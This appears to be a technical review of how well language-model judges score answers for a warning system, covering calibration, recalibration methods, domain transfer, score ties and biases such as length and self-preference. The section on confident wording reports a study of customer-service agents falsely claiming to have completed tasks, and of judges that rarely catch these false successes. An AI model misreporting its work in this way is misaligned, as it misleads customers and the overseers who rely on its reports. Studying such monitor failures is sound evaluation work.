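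Now replace each score with the share of answers in its group that were correct, so 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.8 becomes 0.50 and 0.6 becomes 0:

| | Original scores | Replaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.292 | 0.175 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.78 |

AUROC did not change. Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to the scores never changes it, because $g(s_1) > g(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1 > s_2$, so every pair of scores stays in the same order. This is true however badly $g$ distorts the scores, so a high AUROC is no evidence of calibration.

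The remaining Brier score of 0.175 comes from right and wrong answers that share a score, and relabelling the scores cannot separate them. Relabelling does change the meaning of a threshold, so a threshold of 0.7 flags six answers after the replacement instead of two.

Not all papers use "calibration" in this sense. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it for ranking. *PRECISE* (2026), which tests judges of search results, calls Claude 3 Sonnet excellently calibrated because nearly all relevant documents scored at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones scored 0.4 or less. This shows good discrimination but doesn't establish whether 80% of the documents scored 0.8 were relevant.

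### How overconfident the models are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. Each judge was asked to pick the better answer, and its confidence was measured in three ways: a number from 0 to 100 that the judge gave, how often it made the same choice over ten runs, and the probability it put on its choice. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for some of the judges.

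| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | Stated confidence | Ten runs | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

Running the judge ten times gave worse results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A judge that makes the same mistake on every run gets a confidence of 100%.

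The largest calibration errors may be too high. Random guessing would get half the pairs right, so an accuracy of 20% is hard to explain as ordinary bad judgement. The scoring may have counted something else as an error, such as a verdict that changed when the answers swapped places, which would inflate the calibration error for Mistral-Nemo. The finding doesn't depend on that model, though, because GPT-4.1 was right more often than chance and still overstated its accuracy by a wide margin.

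Tian and colleagues also had one model read several judges' verdicts and explanations before deciding. With Qwen3-235B as that model, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and calibration error fell from 12 points to 6. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 50% and calibration error rose to 44 points. A plain majority vote reached 80% accuracy with a calibration error of 11 points, so a panel may provide most of its benefit without the extra model.

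*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports better calibration. The judge scored two answers, and a curve fitted to human choices converted the gap between the scores into a probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring one. The average calibration error was 0.050 to 0.058 across three collections of comparisons, and the worst judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was overconfident by about ten percentage points. The two results are compatible because Tian and colleagues tested raw confidence, while this paper tested the fitted probabilities. It also measured agreement with people's preferences, which is an easier target than spotting a subtle error.

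Both studies concern choices between two answers, whereas a warning system scores one answer at a time. The closest large test of recent commercial models has them rate their own answers. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and had 15 models answer each one three times, stating the probability that their answer was correct. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses among four options and says "25%" every time gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

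| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about as accurate as the volunteer. The best models did as well as a person with internet access and a minute per question, so overconfidence is not a fixed trait of language models. But a newer or cheaper model can be far worse than an older one from the same company, as Flash-Lite was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a generation older. Developers often choose small models as judges because judging each answer requires an extra call, but in this test the larger model of each generation was always better calibrated.

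Calibration also varies with task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A single downward correction would therefore make scores on easy questions less accurate, and it would no longer fit once users began to ask harder ones.

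### Scores that cluster and tie

Another problem is that judges hardly use the lower part of a rating scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. Each judge rated every response separately, ten times, without a reference answer. Two of the strongest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. A rejected response may still be decent, so a 7 isn't necessarily a mistake, but it leaves little room for the preferred response to score higher.

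The result is many ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs, lower in about 7%, and the same in 43%. On a scale of 1 to 10, ties fell to 27%, and the share in the wrong order rose to about 12%. The wider scale still helped this judge on balance, because correct orderings increased by more than incorrect ones. InternLM2.5 20B got no net benefit. Its ties fell from 69% to 34%, but its correct and incorrect orderings grew by about the same amount.

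Tied scores limit which thresholds are useful in a warning system. If most answers score 8, a threshold of 8 flags almost none of them, while a threshold of 9 flags nearly all.

The ratings also changed from run to run. The most stable judges gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. If the threshold is 7 and the 60-day reply gets a 6 on some runs and a 7 on others, only some of the customers who ask the same question and get that reply will see a warning. Turning off the randomness makes the ratings repeatable but no more accurate.

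Girrbach and colleagues tested three remedies that use the judge's output probabilities or internal activations instead of the number it writes. The first is the probability-weighted rating, as in G-Eval. The second asks the judge "Is this response good?" and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The third uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations just before it gives its rating.

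Most of their tests used preferences, but one used JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct. The table gives the share of those pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. The researchers broke ties in the written ratings at random, so chance is 0.50.

| Judge | Written rating, 1 to 10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
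| Qwen3 14B | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

These may be the most sobering results in the section because the set-up is close to a live system, with the judge rating a single answer to a question of fact or logic without a reference. The written rating ranked the right answer first only about 60% of the time. JudgeBench is deliberately hard and these are mid-sized open models, so a stronger judge should do better on everyday questions. The probes did far better on the same pairs, scoring at least 0.75 for every judge and up to 0.90 for the best. That is a surprisingly large improvement for a small classifier trained mostly on preferences, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

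The table also bears on whether to ask the judge for a number or a pass/fail verdict. With a pass/fail verdict, the operator can't adjust the cut-off directly. If there are too many false alarms, the operator can only reword the prompt, which may not help. A number lets the operator move the threshold, but this helps only if the judge's scores are spread out, and often they aren't.

Using the probability behind a yes/no verdict avoids part of this problem. On JudgeBench, it beat the written rating for all four judges, by 0.03 to 0.08. Its calibration also has a clear meaning, because whether an answer is correct can be checked. But the probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and they correlated less well than the written rating with five-point grades from people or GPT-4 (0.46 to 0.53 on average, against 0.53 to 0.63). A yes/no question therefore seems better for accuracy, and a graded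 scale for something like completeness, since an answer can be partly complete. Neither internal score is safe to adopt untested, because the weighted rating dropped below chance for Qwen3 14B, and Prometheus, a model trained for judging, didn't follow either prompt and produced almost no usable scores.

### How much one score can be trusted

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated method can still give different confidence values when someone rewords the prompt slightly. Two studies from 2026 try to measure how unreliable a single score is.

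Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from school testing. Examiners can't observe a pupil's ability, so they infer it from the answers to many questions of differing difficulty. Choi and colleagues treat the quality of a text in the same way and infer it from the ratings that one judge gives under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The model is

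$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

where $Y_{pj}$ is the rating of text $j$ under prompt $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the text's hidden quality. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to give at least a $k$, and $\alpha_p$ controls how sharply it switches.

The fitted model gives an estimate of each text's quality and a margin of uncertainty around it. Reliability is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between texts:

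$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

Choi and colleagues accept a judge if its reliability, $\rho$, is above 0.7 and a measure of how much the prompt version matters is below 0.1. They tested seven judges on whether a summary is consistent with its source, a task close to checking groundedness. Only GPT-4o and one of the two Llama 4 models met both standards. GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.88, but its prompt measure was 0.92. On relevance, all seven judges had reliabilities above 0.8.

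This test is better for ruling out unreliable judges than for confirming reliable ones, because it doesn't check verdicts against correct answers. A judge that wrongly treats 60 days as the shop's limit will pass by approving the 60-day reply under every version of the prompt.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a judge's ratings. This method learns from labelled examples how far the judge's ratings tend to be from human ones, then replaces each new rating with a set of plausible grades. It guarantees how often the sets contain the human grade on average, but not that the set for any particular text does. On a scale of 1 to 5, the sets for relevance contained about three grades. The sets for fluency and for consistency with the source contained about 4.9, so the judge's ratings ruled out almost none of the five grades.

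The other test looked for circular preferences, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of comparisons were inconsistent in this way, but between a third and two-thirds of the documents had at least one circle.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration methods differ mainly in the kind of function that the developer fits to the labelled answers.

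Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $T$:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For a score of 0.9 and $T = 2$, the odds are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, and their logarithm is 2.20. Dividing by 2 gives 1.10, which $\sigma$ converts back to a probability of 0.75. Any $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which helps when a judge is overconfident. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports near-perfect calibration with $T = 1.75$ for a small model trained to compare answers with references. That setting turns 0.9 into 0.78.

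Software chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled answers. Log loss is $-\ln$ of the probability the score gave to the true outcome. For an answer scored 0.9, scaling with $T = 2$ reduces the loss from 2.30 to 1.39 if the answer is wrong, but raises it from 0.11 to 0.29 if the answer is correct. The fitted $T$ is a compromise between these two effects.

For the ten answers at the start of this section, the best $T$ is about 3.7, which changes the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.64, 0.59 and 0.53. The average is now 0.60, which is still too high for answers that are right half the time. Temperature scaling can't do better here because it never moves a score across 0.5.

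Platt scaling can, because it adds a shift:

$$g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(s) + b)$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = -1.1$, the three scores become 0.75, 0.57 and 0.33. Software fits $a$ and $b$ together, again by minimizing log loss. The shift $b$ adjusts the scores for how often answers in the labelled set are wrong, which is useful as long as that rate stays the same.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It sorts the answers by score and computes the share correct at each score. If a score has a larger share correct than the next score up, it merges the two groups, and it repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises. The ten answers need no merging, so they get the same values as in the earlier replacement (0.75, 0.50 and 0). If only one of the four answers at 0.9 had been correct, isotonic regression would have merged them with the four at 0.8 and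 given all eight a score of 0.375 (3/8). Merged answers share a score, so a threshold can no longer separate them, and AUROC can change.

The example also shows the method's weakness with small samples. The method assigns every future answer scored 0.6 a zero chance of being correct, based on only two answers.

### When the questions change

A developer who has recalibrated a judge on questions about returns may want to use it for warranties as well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well recalibration carries over from one type of task to another. They used eight types, which they call domains: school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, questions about a passage, two kinds of yes/no question, summaries, computer code, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions in each domain. Thirteen judges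 then saw each question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and rated the correctness of the model's answer from 0 to 1.

A transfer means fitting the recalibration in one domain and testing it in another, so eight domains give 56 ordered pairs for each judge. There were 448 transfers for the eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters, 224 for four somewhat larger judges and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the main experiment with answers from a second small model added 448, for a total of 1,176.

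Each fit used 24 labelled answers from the old domain, and each test used 24 from the new one. The remaining 16 answers in the new domain served for a rival approach, which was to fit the recalibration there directly. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which recalibration made the Brier score worse than leaving the scores alone. These are the results for the main 448:

| Method | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
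|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | one other domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Isotonic | one other domain | −0.078 | 0.33 |
| Temperature | one other domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature | all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

Afrin and Shihab's headline comparison is between a harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling with 16 new labels and 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted elsewhere, so both the method and the labels differ. For temperature scaling alone, the new labels cut the harm rate only from 0.13 to 0.09, with widely overlapping margins of error. For Platt scaling, they cut it from 0.34 to 0.12. Local labels therefore matter most for a method that adjusts to how often answers are wrong, since that rate tends to differ between domains. The Platt fits were also fragile with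 only 24 labels. In a fifth of them, $a$ fell almost to zero, which gave every answer practically the same score.

The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the raw scores to about 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 that scoring every answer 0.5 would have given. Much of the improvement from temperature scaling may have come from making confidently wrong judges less confident. The judges' average AUROC was 0.61, which is low given that they could see the correct answer.

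That weakness limits how far the numbers apply to a system with a strong judge. The four larger open models had better raw scores (a Brier score of 0.299), but Platt scaling fitted elsewhere made them worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284 on average, whereas fitting on 16 local answers lowered it to 0.180 and never made it worse. The Claude result is only a hint, because it comes from one judge with 24 test answers per transfer, but it makes sense that a correction fitted elsewhere would do more damage to scores that were nearly right.

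All of these tests kept the reference answers, which a live system usually lacks, and there is no obvious reason why calibration would carry over better without them.

Developers can't safely avoid collecting labels for a new subject by checking that accuracy is unchanged. Even if the first model is right 70% of the time on both returns and warranties, the old recalibration may not fit the new subject. Afrin and Shihab give a counterexample. In the old domain, half the answers score 0.25 and a quarter of those are correct, while the other half score 0.75 and three-quarters of those are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In the new domain the scores are distributed the same way, but three-quarters of the answers at 0.25 are correct and only a quarter of those at 0.75. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy gap was also a poor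 guide in the experiments. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, and fell to 0.09 with the second model's answers.

Another shortcut is to use the new domain's questions and scores without labelling anything. Afrin and Shihab prove that no such method can guarantee calibration unless the developer assumes something about how the domains are related. For example, every answer in the new domain might look alike and get the same score, whether 25% or 75% of them are correct. The unlabelled data would be identical in both cases, so any method must produce the same probability $q$ in both. If $q$ is 0.5, it is off by 0.25 in each case, and any other value is off by more in one of them.

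A developer can solve the problem by giving extra weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones, provided the weights are exact and the same question and answer would be equally likely to be correct in either domain. The method failed on the real tasks because the old and new questions had so little in common that hardly any old example deserved extra weight. Platt scaling had an average Brier score of 0.362 both with and without the weights.

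Recalibration can improve the probabilities and still make the warnings worse. Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer scoring at least 0.5, then applied Platt scaling fitted on the other domains and kept the same cut-off. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the decisions were worse by the measure they had fixed in advance. In a shop's assistant that put a warning on every answer below the cut-off, the same change would have raised the share of replies with a warning from 26% to 63%.

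## Experiments on what distorts scores

Something other than correctness, such as confident wording, can raise or lower a score, so that right and wrong answers end up with the same score. Recalibration can't then separate them. To find such influences, researchers change one thing, such as an answer's wording or the documents given to the judge, and check whether the score still follows correctness.

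### Length and polish

Long answers often deserve better scores because they cover more, so comparing the scores of long and short answers gives only weak evidence of length bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) instead added the same harmless filler text to answers. They tested eight judges (four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax) on LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges. On their measure of verbosity bias, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 0.547 and the MiniMax models scored roughly 0.13, so filler swayed the stronger judges much less but still had some effect.

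Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. This problem mostly disappears in a warning system where the judge scores one answer at a time. Filler probably still distorts the scores, and the system will miss a wrong answer if padding lifts its score above the threshold.

Polished writing may have a similar effect. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) cites Feuer and colleagues, who concluded that judges give too much weight to writing style and too little to correctness and safety.

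Judges can also fail correct answers for being terse. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. For every 100 answers, the judge passed about 1 that the humans considered wrong and failed about 11 that they considered correct, sometimes because the answer lacked detail. It caught 97% of the wrong answers, but 28% of its flags were false alarms.

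In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that judges' groundedness scores matched human scores less well as answers got longer. Short answers tended to be either fully supported by the retrieved text or severely unsupported, while many long ones were partly supported. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave full marks to many long answers that contained unsupported material, so a warning system based on its scores would fail to flag them.

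A common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. The prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes this instruction, along with instructions to disregard the order of the responses and the names of the assistants. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a developer still has to test it, for example by adding filler to answers that people have already labelled and counting how many cross the threshold.

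### Confident wording

A customer who reads "Your refund has been processed" will probably stop asking about it, even if no refund was made. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an AI agent (a language model that can take actions through software) claims to have completed a task but the records show otherwise.

Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. A program determined whether each run had succeeded by checking the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of those. Five judges read a sample of 295 runs, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and stated their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge at telling false successes from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.64. A simple classifier trained only on the frequencies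 of words and word pairs in labelled runs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

The next table compares that judge with the classifier when each flags the runs it considers most suspicious.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found by the judge | False successes found by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 51% |
| 10% | 13% | 72% |
| 20% | 25% | 89% |

Flagging runs at random would find 5%, 10% and 20%, so the judge was barely better than chance.

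However, the precision figures for the two methods are not directly comparable, because the methods were tested on different mixes of runs. At a 5% flag rate, Advani reports a precision of 56% for the judge and 72% for the classifier. These figures are consistent with the recall figures only if almost half the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. At a base rate of 7%, the judge's precision would be about 10%. Its recall would change little, because the judge hardly separates false successes from other runs and so flags about the same share of each.

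Advani attributes the problem to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, the judges' failure scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. This alone doesn't prove that confident wording misled them, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Deleting the closing message, a more direct test, changed the judges' AUROC by between −0.02 and +0.08, so the message can explain only part of the problem. In a preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure as confident claims of completion changed about 20% to 25% of verdicts for both judges and classifiers.

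Advani's other remedies were a checklist, a turn-by-turn review, removing everything the agent had written, and giving the judge the full task specification. None raised any judge above 0.64. A second set of tests, on agents using personal apps, provides little evidence about how good the judges were. The best AUROC was 0.54, but the tests compared false successes with admitted failures and asked the judges whether the task was complete. A perfect judge would have marked every run as failed and scored 0.50.

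The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.67–0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a simpler version recovered to 0.79–0.83. The labels also came partly from phrases in the closing message, which could have given the classifier an unfair advantage, but a version trained without that message did almost as well. The safest way to check a refund is to look in the database.

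People can also deliberately word a text so that a judge scores it too highly.

### Preference for text written by AI

A judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own writing. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, describes self-bias, in which a model favours its own answers, and family bias, in which it favours answers from related models. Both are easy to confuse with a general bias towards AI-written text.

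Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, collected 157 questions from patients with prostate cancer, each with the care team's actual reply and a draft by a GPT-4 system that had access to the patient's records. Three clinicians scored both without knowing which was which. They rated the care team higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and GPT-4 higher only on empathy.

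Four models then scored the same texts with the same rubric. According to Hao and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all favoured the GPT-4 drafts. The paper contradicts itself about GPT-4, because a figure caption gives its average as 17.7 out of 20 for the drafts and 19.45 for the care team. The averages for the other three are consistent with the text:

| Judge | GPT-4 drafts | Care team's replies | Difference |
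|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

Hao and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured the drafts because they resembled the judges' own writing. But if self-preference or family bias were the cause, GPT-4o should have favoured the drafts more than the judges from other companies did, and it didn't. The three judges may all favour AI-written text, or they may have rewarded something else in the drafts. Length is an unlikely explanation because the drafts averaged 135 words and the replies 132, but the content differed. Care teams often dealt with the most urgent question and asked the patient to phone about the rest, which a judge could mark as incomplete.

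A cleaner experiment would have models from two companies answer the same questions and then judge both sets of answers, matched for correctness. Self-preference would be how much higher each judge scored its own company's answers than the other judge did.

The judge in a warning system scores only AI-written answers, so a uniform bias toward AI text would raise every score by about the same amount. The system would then miss unreliable answers if the developer chose the threshold using human-written answers, but recalibration can correct this. Self-preference is harder to correct if it is strongest for answers the judge would have written itself, including wrong ones.

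Judges may also be less accurate on AI-written text. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge's pass/fail verdicts agreed with experts' at a kappa of 0.60 on 30 human-written solutions and 0.40 on 15 AI-written ones. The samples are too small to establish a difference, but the result is a reason to validate a judge on the kind of text it will score.

Krumdick and colleagues report that giving judges human-written reference answers reduced self-preference. Using a judge from another company is simpler, but the results from the patient messages suggest that such a judge would still favor AI text in general.

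### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether a model can mark answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Their 200 questions covered maths, reasoning, business and finance. Six models answered every question, and three analysts with financial training marked each response against a correct solution. After the researchers removed responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, 1,036 remained. Five of the six models then served as judges.

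Each judge worked without a reference answer, with a reference it had written itself, or with one written or corrected by a person. The table gives the judges' agreement with the analysts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. The values appear to be corrected for chance, like kappa.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered incorrectly, no reference | Answered incorrectly, own reference | Answered incorrectly, human reference |
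|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

For three of these judges, agreement dropped sharply on questions they couldn't answer. Yi was a poor judge whether or not it could answer the question. Some of the drop could come from the kappa paradox, because the other models probably got most of these questions wrong too. But human-written references raised agreement on the same questions to between 0.57 and 0.72, so the judges clearly lacked knowledge.

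A reference written by the judge helped much less because it contained the judge's own mistake. GPT-4 had written the original references for 40 of the questions, and 15 of those references were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

The quality of the reference mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more closely using human-written references than GPT-4o did using AI-written ones. Newer judges can answer many of these questions, so the problem now arises with harder questions.

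### Mistakes the two models share

A judge that can't answer a question correctly can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the first model's. The worst case is when both models have learned the same false information. If both have learned that the shop allows 60 days, the judge will give the 60-day reply a high score, and the customer will see no warning.

Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The judge would also get 100 wrong if it answered them itself, and it flags any answer that differs from its own. In the first column below, the two models give the same wrong answer to 10 questions, about as many as we would expect if their errors were unrelated. In the second, they give the same wrong answer to 60. In both columns, all the judge's other mistakes are on questions the first model gets right.

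| | 10 shared errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Misses | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 90 | 40 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |

The judge has the same amount of knowledge in both cases, and its flags are equally precise. The system with more shared errors looks better to someone monitoring the flags, because it raises fewer false alarms. A developer who checks only flagged answers would never notice the problem, because shared errors appear only among the answers that pass.

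A judge can share errors with the model it scores because both learned from the same web pages or because the same company trained them. To catch a shared error, the judge needs information that the other model didn't have or didn't use, such as a current policy document, a database record or web search results.

### What the judge can see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much it helps judges to see more material. They ran the same judges with the same prompts and changed only what the judges saw. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range per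 square foot.

The main comparison measured the judges' balanced accuracy on claims that people had already checked against source documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong claims a judge flags and the share of correct claims it passes, so chance is 0.5. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Providing the source improved accuracy far more than switching judges did, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

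Not all extra material helped. A plausible but wrong document raised the number of complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Both numbers are high partly because the researchers pooled all complaints from three runs, but the increase is a concern for any system that sometimes retrieves the wrong page, because correct answers would get more warnings. Reference answers helped with questions that had a single answer. With news summaries, however, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because judges treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors.

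With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text. Mixing the right document with ten irrelevant ones reduced recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In another test, giving the judge the requirements the answer had to meet cut false complaints by 3.59, the largest reduction from any input.

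For some of these results, another language model decided whether a complaint matched a human-marked error, and no person checked those decisions. The balanced-accuracy results don't have this weakness. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down detailed predictions before running the tests, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set.

Acting on scores from a poorly informed judge can make a system's answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their responses using a judge's feedback. When the judge saw the response without the instructions for it, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%.

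Even when it has the source text, a judge may be better at checking whether the source supports an answer than whether the answer is correct. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The judge received the same retrieved text as the chatbot and scored answers from 0 to 2. Its average groundedness score was 1.667, close to the human average of 1.632. Its average correctness score was 1.442, compared with 1.240 from the humans, and its agreement with them was low (kappa = 0.144). Because the judge tended to score correctness higher than the humans did, a warning based on that score would tend to miss errors.

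Some researchers ask a judge for scores without giving it the evidence needed to justify them. In *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality*, Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos (2026) had a judge rate accuracy and faithfulness from the question and answer alone, without the retrieved papers. One search method found the right paper for about 94% of questions and a standard method for about 47%, but their average overall scores were 3.94 and 3.60 out of 5. The scores only weakly reflected the quality of the evidence, although other papers may also have supported good answers.

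The first model skipped the search in 57 cases in that experiment. The judge accepted 30 of the resulting answers as genuine attempts, though no retrieved evidence supported them. A reply stating that the available information was insufficient got 0 on every scale, as the scoring rules required. A live system using those rules would put a warning on an honest refusal and might show an unsupported answer without one.

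### When a panel helps

How much a panel helps depends on how often its judges make the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues tested panels made by sampling one judge several times. To predict a panel's accuracy, they gave each question its own probability $q$ that a vote on it will be correct, drawn from a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

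Here $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote and $\rho$ is the correlation between the votes' errors. As $\rho$ approaches 0, every question has nearly the same $q$, so mistakes are independent and a majority can correct them. As $\rho$ approaches 1, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for almost every question, so extra votes just repeat the first. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives these accuracies for a majority of five votes:

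| Correlation of errors | Accuracy of five votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 71% |

On LLMBar, the correlations between errors were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges, which removed most of the hoped-for benefit of combining votes. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by less than 1. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have, so using several companies' models doesn't guarantee independent errors.

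Li and colleagues at Wells Fargo make a better case for panels by choosing judges separately for each answer from a pool of ten models. They trained small classifiers to predict whether each judge's score would be close to a human expert's, based on features such as the text's length, readability and topic. The system picks the judges predicted to be most reliable on that answer and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

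They measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of answers that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are the results for groundedness:

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Judges chosen for each answer | 0.68 |
| All ten judges, with fixed weights fitted to human scores | 0.65 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
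| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |

A plain average of the judges' scores did worse than the best single judge, so adding weak judges can do harm. Choosing judges for each answer helped, but the improvement over the best single judge amounts to ordering about 84% of pairs correctly instead of 82%, ignoring ties. The gains for completeness ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 across three datasets.

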